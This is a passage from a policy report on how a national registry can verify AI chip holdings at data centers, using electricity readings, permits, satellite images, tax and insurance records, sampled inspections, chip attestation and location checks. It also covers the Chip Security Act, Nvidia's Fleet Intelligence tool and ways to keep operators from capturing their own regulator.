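Electricity data is useful because AI servers use a lot of power and the company that sells it is usually independent of the operator. In many host states that company is publicly owned, so a registry may be able to get hourly readings by asking another part of the government.

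The check starts with a server's published power rating. Suppose the example campus uses the DGX B200, an eight-chip server that NVIDIA rates at a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts. Cooling, power losses and lighting add to the demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centers from public evidence, assumes that a hyperscaler's site at its peak needs 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment. For other operators it assumes 1.4 times. With the lower figure:

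servers = 2,500 × 14.3 kilowatts = 35.75 megawatts

whole campus = 35.75 × 1.2 = 42.9 megawatts

Now suppose someone removes 200 chips, or 25 servers:

25 × 14.3 kilowatts × 1.2 = 429 kilowatts, or 0.43 megawatts

This is 1% of the campus's maximum demand, and ordinary changes in load can easily hide it. A B200 chip draws about 140 watts when idle and up to 1,000 watts under load, according to Vultr's *Hardware Overview*, a cloud company's guide to its own machines. A chip that goes idle therefore cuts the campus's demand by up to 860 watts, or about 1.03 kilowatts with cooling. If 416 chips, or 2% of the stock, went idle together, demand could fall by as much as if 200 chips had left. This could happen when one customer finishes a job on 52 servers. The 60 unaccounted-for chips in the balance would be even harder to detect, and the five unresolved ones would be impossible to detect.

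An undeclared hall is a different matter. If it held 500 servers, with 4,000 chips, its maximum demand would be:

500 × 14.3 kilowatts × 1.2 = 8.58 megawatts

A building that the operator had declared as empty, or as a warehouse, could not plausibly use that much. But officials need a reading for the building itself, because the campus's main meter may not reveal the discrepancy. If the whole campus, including the hidden hall, ran at 80% of its maximum, it would draw about 41.2 megawatts, which is less than the 42.9 megawatts that the declared servers could draw on their own.

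A dishonest operator could also hide servers by overstating its cooling overhead. If it stated an overhead of 1.4 when the true figure was 1.2, the declared servers would appear to account for just over 50 megawatts, and the operator could run more than 400 extra servers without exceeding that figure. The state should therefore measure the overhead by metering the computing equipment and the cooling separately. It also has to allow for other equipment in the halls. Epoch AI estimates the power of all computing equipment by adding 14% to that of the AI servers, which would raise the estimate for the example campus from 42.9 to 48.9 megawatts.

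Meter readings can't show which chips the campus uses either. NVIDIA rates its newer DGX B300 server at 14.5 kilowatts. If the campus replaced all its servers with that model, its estimated demand would rise only from 42.9 to 43.5 megawatts.

Officials should ask for measured electricity consumption, not the capacity reserved in the supply contract. Data centers in the Netherlands use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, according to research by the think tank Leitmotiv, cited in *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* by the Dutch research group SOMO. If the example campus had reserved three times its maximum demand, an official who estimated its chip count from the contract would expect 60,000 chips instead of 20,000.

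Some sites also generate their own electricity, so the grid company's meter misses part of the load. Fuel deliveries may then be a better guide, or the state can put its own meter on the generators.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious use for power meters. Sensors inside data centers would test whether a company's declared computing work adds up to the total its chips could have done. This would help a verifier learn what the chips are used for, but it would require new equipment and poses unsolved technical problems. A utility's existing meters are enough to look for an undeclared hall.

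### Permits and satellite images

A registry can learn of a data center from building permits years before the first chip arrives. These permits usually name the owner and the address and may include floor plans. Air pollution permits are useful too, because data centers normally have backup diesel generators. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and their capacity, which companies often design to cover the site's peak demand. But some of the largest AI sites have much less backup power than their peak demand.

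A host state can ask its local governments for these files, including unpublished ones. The registry can then add the company behind each site to its list of companies that ought to report. A permit does not prove that anybody built the site or filled it with chips. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of a data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Satellite images show what was built. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are free and frequent. They are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, but too coarse to count the fans on a cooling unit. An official could use them to check the whole country for construction every few months, and buy sharper commercial images only for suspicious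 sites. Interpreting the images takes some skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyze them, and that another tracker, SemiAnalysis, sells its model to companies.

Satellites detect large data centers much more reliably than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a classifier that found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site.

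The example campus, at about 43 megawatts, would be easy to detect. The hidden hall with 4,000 chips would be too small to detect reliably if it stood alone. A company with 64 H100s, the minimum for reporting under the model clause, would be almost impossible to detect.

Satellite images allow only a rough estimate of how many chips a site holds, and they don't show who is renting them. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. With that margin, an estimate of 20,000 chips could easily mean anything from about 14,300 to 28,000, even when the chip model is known. Misidentifying equipment can produce much larger errors. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at the Wisconsin site for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's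 standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of the cluster a government wants to find within its borders. They rate supply chain records as very useful down to 1,000 H100s and somewhat useful down to 16. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful only from 10,000 and somewhat useful at 1,000. Power monitoring is rated somewhat useful from 10,000, with no rating below that. A small agency that can fund only one of the three should therefore start with supply chain records. Baker and colleagues also class satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to their main methods.

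### Tax and insurance records

Companies also describe their hardware to tax authorities and insurers. These records get little discussion in the verification papers, so their value for a registry is largely untested.

Tax files can show what a company paid for equipment, when it started using it and when it wrote it off. Companies have a reason to list everything they own if they can deduct the cost from their taxable profit, but a reason to list less if they pay tax on the value of their property. Officials should find out which applies before treating a low figure as suspicious. The files give values, often for a whole company, and leased chips may be on the books of a foreign owner. Tax secrecy rules are strict, so a registry will normally need a clause in the law to see the files. The tax authority could instead answer a narrow question, such as whether a company's declared equipment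 is worth more than a given amount.

An insurance policy may list the value of the equipment at each address. A company that understates this value risks an incomplete payment after a fire, so a policy that covers much more hardware than the registry shows gives the regulator reason to ask about the difference. If the example campus held H100s at the 2025 price, its 20,000 chips would be worth about $625 million. Coverage of $750 million could mean another 4,000 chips, or just a higher estimate of the declared chips' replacement cost.

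Insurance claims may be more useful than the policies because they can reveal chip thefts that an operator reported to its insurer but not to the registry. The state can require operators to submit their policies and claims, then confirm them with the insurer. This will not work everywhere, since some large companies carry the risk themselves or buy one policy for sites all over the world.

### When matching records prove nothing

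Several documents can agree because they all copy the same figure. Suppose a server company invoices 500 servers but ships only 480. The importer attaches the invoice to its customs declaration, a customs officer accepts the quantity, and the operator's staff copy it into the asset inventory. All three records would show 500. The customs entry would provide no independent check on the inventory, whereas a count by an officer who opened the crates would provide a strong one. For each outside record, the registry should find out who first wrote the figure down and whether that person had seen the hardware.

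An American criminal case from March 2026 suggests how far false records can spread. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as the supposed end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. When the manufacturer audited the company's stock in August 2025, the alleged conspirators showed it thousands of dummy servers. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, they used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

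If the charges are true, the manufacturer's sales records, the buyer's purchase records and the stickers in the warehouse would all have agreed. The manufacturer's interest differed from the buyer's, but some of the manufacturer's own people allegedly shared the buyer's interest. A useful outside record would have had to come from someone with no part in the scheme.

The electricity company might have been one such source. Its meter could not have disproved a claim that the servers were in storage, but an official could have asked where the buyer planned to use them. At H100 server prices, $2.5 billion buys about 10,000 servers with 80,000 chips, which would need roughly 80 megawatts. A buyer with no plan for anything like that much power should have attracted attention.

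### How to resolve a discrepancy

The IAEA handbook lets each state's authority decide what to do when unaccounted-for material exceeds a set limit. For chips, one missing chip can be enough to prompt a question, since software can list the missing serial numbers. The later steps take more of a small agency's time, so it should go only as far as the case requires. The time limits below are suggestions.

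| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The registry sends the operator the serial numbers and asks where the chips are | One working day after the comparison |
| Deadline | The operator answers in writing, with documents | Five working days after the query |
| Document trail | Officials confirm the answer with someone other than the operator | Ten working days after the answer |
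| Recount | The operator stops moving hardware in the affected racks, and officials supervise a new count | Five working days after the document trail fails |
| Site visit | Officials go without notice to the places where the chips could be, including other sites and repair shops | Five working days after the recount |
| Sanction | The registry imposes a fine or refers the case to the police | After the operator has had a hearing |

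The regulator should ask where the chips are, without suggesting an explanation, so that the operator has to account for each one. If asked whether 60 chips are away for repair, the operator can simply say yes. At the example campus, the documents accounted for the 45 repairs and the recount accounted for the ten scanning errors. Only the remaining five chips would justify a site visit.

Officials should sometimes act before querying the operator. If a supposedly empty building is using 8 megawatts, they should visit the site first, because a letter would give the operator time to clear it. If chips may be about to leave the country, officials should give the serial numbers to customs on the first day.

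Setting the sanction is harder, since the registry may never learn what happened to the five chips. Under the chain of custody in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the last company known to have held a diverted chip is responsible for it, which gives every holder a reason to prevent losses. If the same rule covered all missing chips, the operator of the example campus would be responsible for the five. But a heavy fine for every loss would tempt operators to invent explanations, so the penalty for a false answer should be much larger than the penalty for an admitted loss. The 45 unreported repairs are an offense under the model clause whatever happened to the chips, though a warning may be enough for a first offense.

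The head of the registry should decide in writing whether to close a case of missing chips, and record whether the chips were found, the books or the count was wrong, or the loss remains unexplained. That decision shouldn't be left to the operator, or to the official who did the count, who may want to defend it. The operator can appeal against a sanction, but a case should never close just because a deadline has passed or the operator has paid a fine.

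The registry should list the five chips as "unexplained" and remove them from the count of chips at the campus. Their serial numbers should stay in the registry and on a list that customs and the manufacturer can check. If one of the chips later turns up in a shipment or a warranty claim, the head of the registry should reopen the case.

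## Inspecting hardware by sample and by electronic identity

Invoices, customs entries and meter readings can reveal that an operator's total is wrong, but they can't show that a particular chip is in its rack. An official has to check that in person or by querying the chip electronically. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) lists national inspections among the functions of a state's nuclear authority. A small team can make such inspections useful for a chip registry by checking a random sample of the hardware.

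### A visit to the example campus

Suppose four officials arrive at the example campus without notice at nine in the morning. The registry has a list of the 20,000 chips there, based on the last quarterly report and later notices. The evening before, the officials froze this list by saving a copy that nobody may change. The operator gets one hour to declare any movements from the past three working days, which the model clause would not yet have required it to report. After that hour the list is final, and no AI server moves without an inspector's knowledge until the team leaves. Without a freeze, the operator could explain any mismatch by saying that the server had moved that morning.

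The officials wait until this point to draw the sample because an earlier selection could leak. They number the lines of the list and use software on their own laptop to pick from them at random. They can set the software's starting number by rolling dice in front of the operator, an easy precaution that lets both sides repeat the draw later and confirm that nobody tampered with it. The officials then announce the selected servers one hall at a time.

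The inspector walks to the rack position on the list, reads the serial number on the server's case and photographs it. Chip serial numbers are harder to read because the chips usually sit under cooling equipment inside the case, and opening it interrupts a customer's work. For most servers, the inspector will have to read the chips' numbers through management software, and open the case only for a few idle machines.

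The inspector marks each line as a match, a mismatch or not seen. If a server is busy or behind a locked door, it stays "not seen" until the operator provides access. The inspector should not accept a substitute, because the operator would then be choosing part of the sample. Some mismatches will be innocent. For example, if the operator had failed to report a year of chip replacements, about six chips in a sample of 298 would not match their recorded serial numbers.

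The checks so far start from the list, so they can't find a server that the operator left off it. The team therefore also picks rack positions at random from a floor plan, including some that the operator describes as empty, and looks up whatever hardware it finds there in the frozen list. It does the same on the loading dock and the spares shelf. If the campus had 100 unlisted servers among 2,600 on the floor, checking 77 servers this way would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the team has to be able to enter every room where servers could be, and an undeclared building would be missing from the floor plan too.

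Before leaving, the officials write down what they checked and found, and give the operator a copy. Any mismatch then goes through the same steps as a gap in the chip balance.

### How many items to check

The size of the sample depends on how large a loss the state wants to be able to detect. Let N be the number of items on the list, d the number that are missing or false, and n the number that the team checks. The chance that one particular missing item is outside the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them are outside it is roughly that figure multiplied by itself d times:

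β = (1 − n/N)^d

Here β is the risk the state accepts of overlooking every missing item. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. Solving for n gives the standard approximation:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 200 single chips are missing from the example campus, the calculation is:

n = 20,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/200)) = 297.3

So the team has to check about 298 chips. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA plans inspections similarly. It uses the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material, and its formula approximates an exact one. For the 200 chips, the exact calculation gives a sample of 296, so a registry can safely use the simpler formula.

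Detecting a small loss takes a far larger sample. If only 20 single chips are missing, the team has to check about 2,782. The size of the campus matters much less than the share of chips missing. With 40,000 chips on the list and 400 missing, the team would still have to check about 298, because the share missing is the same.

There is no agreed "significant quantity" for chips, so each state has to choose its own d, and it should do so in writing before the visit. Otherwise officials may check as many servers as they have time for and only afterwards work out what a sample of that size could detect.

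If all 298 chips match, the registry can record that the team would have had a 95% chance of finding a problem if 200 chips had been missing. It cannot record that no chips are missing, because no sample can show that. If one of the 298 is missing, the campus could have lost a single chip or several hundred, so the team should then count the whole hall or draw a larger sample.

A small office can also spread the work over a year. Checking 75 chips on each of four surprise visits gives about the same 95% chance of detection as checking 298 on one visit, provided the 200 chips were already missing at the first visit and the team draws a new sample each time. The state may learn of the loss later, but the operator cannot assume that the year's inspection is over.

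### Chips, servers and racks

In practice, people tend to remove whole servers. If the 200 missing chips were in 25 servers, the list has 2,500 items and 25 of them are missing:

n = 2,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) = 282.3

The 298 chips have to be drawn at random from the whole campus, which would spread them over about 283 servers, so the team has to check about that many. An official who knows that 298 chips would fill 38 servers might decide to visit only 38 and read all eight chips in each. This would work if the 200 missing chips had disappeared one by one from different machines. If they had left in 25 whole servers, the official would have only about a 32% chance of noticing.

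The IAEA plans for the harder case. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* describes a model that assumes an operator takes all the material from as few items as possible. A registry should likewise assume that chips are removed in the largest unit someone could plausibly take. For older hardware this is a server, but Nvidia also sells systems that link 72 chips in one rack. A campus of 20,000 such chips would have 278 racks. Three racks would hold 200 chips, so the team would have to check about 176 of the 278.

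The table applies the formula to several possible goals for the example campus.

| What is missing | Items on the list | Missing items | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips in whole servers | 2,500 servers | 125 | 60 |
| 200 chips in whole servers | 2,500 servers | 25 | 283 |
| 200 single chips | 20,000 chips | 200 | 298 |
| 20 single chips | 20,000 chips | 20 | 2,782 |
| 16 chips in whole servers | 2,500 servers | 2 | 1,941 |

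The last row uses the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A team would have to check more than three-quarters of the campus to be reasonably sure of noticing that loss.

Time is the main constraint. Suppose a pair of inspectors needs five minutes per server. Checking 283 servers from the list and 77 from the floor would take one pair 30 hours, or a team of two pairs about two days. The 2,782 single chips would be in roughly 1,750 servers, which would take the same team about nine days. A state that wants to detect losses that small needs a faster way to identify chips.

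### When an inspector accepts a false match

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every missing or false item they reach. But inspectors misread labels, and a label may not belong to the hardware behind it. If an inspector wrongly accepts a share m of the bad items, the sample has to grow to about n/(1 − m). At a 10% error rate, the sample grows from 298 chips to 331, and at 50% it grows to 595. A team that still inspected only 298 chips at a 50% error rate would have a 78% chance of detection but would report 95%.

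Inspecting a larger sample can make up for a test that occasionally misses bad items, but not for one that always misses them. In the American case of March 2026, the servers that prosecutors describe as dummies allegedly had genuine serial number stickers. An inspector who relied on stickers could have checked every one of those servers and found nothing wrong.

The usual remedy is to combine a quick test on many items with a stricter test on fewer. At the example campus, inspectors could read the case label on all 283 servers, query the chips electronically in 60 of them, and open a handful. The state should not overstate what this achieves. If 25 servers were false in a way that only the electronic query would reveal, the chance of finding one would be about 46%, because only the 60 electronic checks could detect it.

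### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation can provide the stricter test. It works much like the check that a bank's computer makes on a payment card, and takes five steps:

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it sets up a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip. The manufacturer signs an electronic certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip.
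2. The registry's computer sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, usually together with a summary of the low-level software it is running, and sends back the result.
4. The registry's computer uses the public key to check the signature. It also confirms that the reply contains the number it has just sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
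5. The computer checks that the certificate really comes from the manufacturer and that the manufacturer has not withdrawn it. It then looks up the chip in the registry.

A valid reply is good evidence that a particular genuine chip was switched on and connected a moment ago, provided the private key has stayed private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting that key as the main security issue for location checks that use it. Baker and colleagues expect checks built into chips to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress, and warn that some insecure chips may need replacing. They assume the adversary is a determined government with large resources. A host state is mostly worried about companies, so the technology may be good enough for a registry well before it can support a treaty.

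Even a perfect reply does not establish most of what the registry records, including which building the chip is in, who owns it, who is renting it and what they are doing with it. Attestation also covers only the chips that are challenged, so it can test whether a list is correct but not whether it is complete. Unless the certificate already contains the chip's serial number, the state also needs a table from the manufacturer that links each certificate to a serial number.

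A chip's failure to reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may have left the country or may be switched off, in storage or too old to support attestation. If a customer rents the whole machine, the operator may need the customer's cooperation to run the check.

Still, the method would save a small team a lot of time on site. Suppose the registry challenges all 20,000 chips at the example campus and 19,700 reply correctly. Inspectors can then start with the 300 that did not. They still need to inspect a random sample of the rest, because a correct reply does not show that a chip is in its rack. The most convincing test combines the two methods. The inspector connects the registry's own laptop to the server at the rack and sends the challenge from there, which links the chip's identity to a place that an official has seen.

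### Estimating location from signal delay

A remote check can narrow down where a chip is by timing its reply to a challenge. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent came from at most 100 kilometers away. The chip must sign the reply, or the timing would show only that some device was nearby. With several reference servers in known places, the checker can draw a circle around each and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

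The method gives a chip's maximum distance from a reference server, not its exact position. Network equipment and indirect cable routes slow signals down, so even a nearby chip can reply late. A fast reply is therefore much more informative than a slow one, and a state gets useful results only if it has reference servers close to its data centers.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that developers have shown this works on Nvidia's H100s. Two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* say Google already tracks the location of AI chips across its data centers for security purposes. If so, at least one hyperscaler has location records that a host state could ask for.

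The location check is accurate enough to be more useful to an exporting country than to a host state. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Suppose the example campus were in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Johor, so a quicker reply would rule out China. But the check might not distinguish Johor from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait. It also could not reveal that someone had moved 25 servers from a registered hall to a warehouse five miles away.

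Inspection would not have helped with the arrangement reported from Johor either. The chips allegedly stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba used them from abroad, so every chip could have passed.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

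Nvidia changed its position on November 30, 2026, saying it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the free tool to help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software uses server telemetry and signal delay to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, Voltgrid News noted.

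This could become a valuable outside record for a host state like Malaysia, because neoclouds such as Megaspeed are the operators the state knows least about. But it has large gaps. The 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. The requirement is for neoclouds, so it seems to exclude campuses run by Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia's software also will not find chips that Google or Amazon designed for themselves.

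*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says Fleet Intelligence can track processors for audits by the US government. None of the reports mentions access for the country where the chips are. That country could ask Nvidia for access, or require the neoclouds to share whatever they send Nvidia.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not law as of December 4, 2026, but on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.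 Congress had not yet released the final text.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of method open. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits or inventories would be enough, if the Commerce Department chose them. Another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is "company attestations". The phrase appears to mean a company's own assurance, which would be much weaker evidence than a signed reply from a chip.

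Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The objection is sound and applies equally to a host state's own law. Rehman also criticizes the timetable. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so if the bill became law in December 2026 with that deadline, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. The requirement would cover chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already installed at the example campus would probably not be covered until someone moved or sold them.

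Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the electronic options are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. A few weeks later it decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which suggests that Foster was closer to the truth, at least about identifying which country a chip is in.

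The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make the chips themselves less secure. A host state should take this seriously, because its banks and ministries may rent those chips. It may also worry that a foreign government could use the same channel to switch them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, which would not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

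If the Act passes, companies would also have to notify the Commerce Department when an exported chip changes location or is found somewhere other than the place listed in the license application, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Paragraph 7 of the model clause would entitle the host state to a copy of each notification. The host state could also ask to attend any audit held in its territory under the Act.

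### Who holds the keys and runs the server

An electronic check isn't independent if the operator runs the server that sends the challenges. If the operator then emails the registry a file showing that 20,000 chips passed, the state has only received another list from the operator, however good the cryptography is. It is better for Nvidia to run the server because the operator then has less control over the result, but the state now depends on a manufacturer that sells chips to the operator and answers to the American government.

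The state can avoid much of this at modest cost, because checking a signature requires no secret. The private keys should never leave the chips, so neither the registry nor the operator should have copies. The registry needs its own computer, a network connection to the servers, the manufacturer's public key and a current list of withdrawn certificates. It should get the key and the list directly from the manufacturer. It should also create the challenges itself and keep the raw replies so another expert can repeat the check.

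The registry still depends partly on the manufacturer, because it would accept a false chip if the manufacturer issued a false certificate. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips, and a small country can do little about this risk beyond inspecting some of the hardware in person.

The IAEA has faced the same question about instruments in nuclear plants. Operators often have cameras, scales and detectors that would be useful to inspectors, and the agency sometimes shares them as "joint-use equipment". The agency says that sharing may give it data it could not obtain with strictly independent equipment, lets it share the costs, may make inspections less burdensome for operators, and exposes staff to less radiation. All of these benefits except the last apply to data centers. The drawbacks the agency lists also apply. Sharing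 can cast doubt on the independence of its conclusions, it may be hard to ensure that the data is authentic, and safeguards may be easier to defeat.

The agency therefore attaches conditions before it relies on shared equipment. A registry could adopt them with few changes:

| Condition in nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for a chip registry |
|---|---|
| Everyone who shares the equipment signs a joint-use arrangement | The registry, the operator and, if its software is involved, the manufacturer agree in writing who maintains the system, who may change it and which data the state receives |
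| Experts look for weaknesses, treating the plant's operator, with its government's support, as the possible adversary | A security firm that the state hires tests the system on the assumption that the operator might want to mislead it |
| Inspectors can authenticate the data | The chip signs its reply to the registry's own challenge before the data passes through the operator's network |
| A deputy director general approves the use of the equipment | The head of the registry approves the system in writing, and does so again after major changes |

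A weak regulator will find the security test the hardest condition to meet. The test requires rare skills, and each one covers only one version of the software. Since many countries host the same chips, several registries could pay for one assessment and share the findings.

Until someone has done that assessment, a registry can still use electronic results from an operator or from Nvidia. If a chip fails to reply, or replies from the wrong region, inspectors have a good reason to visit its rack. But officials should leave a chip's entry at "declared" when the only evidence is a passing result from a system they do not control. They should change it to "checked" once an inspector has seen the hardware or the registry has run the challenge itself.

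## Keeping the operator from controlling its own oversight

A registry with a good reporting law, outside records and surprise inspections can still end up publishing whatever the operator prefers. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribery. A busy official may accept one plausible explanation for missing chips, then another, until no one at the registry remembers how to check such explanations.

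### Routes to capture

The most obvious way for an operator to gain control of its own oversight is by knowing more than the regulator. An official who can't read a repair ticket will ask the operator's engineer what it means. After a few years, the registry's definitions and its benchmark for a normal error rate may all come from that engineer. Well-staffed regulators are vulnerable too. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* showed this by comparing the EU's data center secrecy clause with Microsoft's own draft.

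Operators can also offer inspectors better jobs. Data center companies want to hire people who can identify chips in a rack and match 20,000 serial numbers, and probably pay them much more than a ministry does. Even if a company promises nothing, an inspector who hopes to work there one day has a reason not to make trouble.

An operator's investment plans can lead the government to put pressure on its own registry. An operator planning its next campus can mention that it is also looking at sites across the border. A minister who wants the campus may then ask the registry to be patient about a late report. In Malaysia, where nearly $100 billion of data center investment is at stake, the registry would find such a request hard to refuse.

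The conflict of interest is strongest when the state is the operator's business partner. G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, has a cloud subsidiary called Core42, and MGX is an investment firm backed by the United Arab Emirates. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Commerce Department gave the UAE government, G42 and Core42 access to license exceptions for certain advanced computing equipment, and said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX. An Emirati official who reported 200 chips missing at a Core42 site would embarrass a national champion and might endanger the country's access to chips. There is no public evidence that officials there have overlooked anything, but they would have unusually strong reasons to. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a state can have a stake in the companies that use the chips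 as well as in those that run them.

A host state can also come to depend on the operator's home government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on exports to China and Macau, requires exporters who want case-by-case review to describe the receiving site's physical security and how the recipient screens its customers. They must also list any intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. That list would help fill the "main user" column, but the rule does not provide for giving the host government a copy. China is not a weak regulator, but the United States could set similar conditions for exports to countries that are. A small registry might then come to rely on the US government to confirm an American operator's figures,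 even though that government has its own interest in the operator's success.

### Gujarat's auditors

The best evidence on how to make inspectors independent comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

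Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, compared with the roughly 24,000 rupees that other plants reported paying. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

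The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, while 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them. The difference therefore seems to come from the incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

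The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state, using software to assign the auditors.

Much of this should apply to a chip registry. The old system resembles SOC 2 audits, in which the cloud company pays its own auditor. Rechecking should work even better for chips than for pollution, because a factory's emissions can vary from week to week without any misreporting, while a server is either in its rack or not.

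But the experiment has limits as a model. Duflo and her colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor on a higher fee could still take money from the plant if nobody rechecked the work. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a small host state may have three that can identify an AI chip. And in the year before the experiment, the regulator had punished about 10% of the plants for polluting by cutting off their utilities at least once. Plants may have cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties.

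The reform also did little to get more plants to submit audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit, and the share among the other plants was not significantly different. Better auditors can make a registry's entries more accurate, but the state still has to find the operators that don't report.

### When someone rigs the draw

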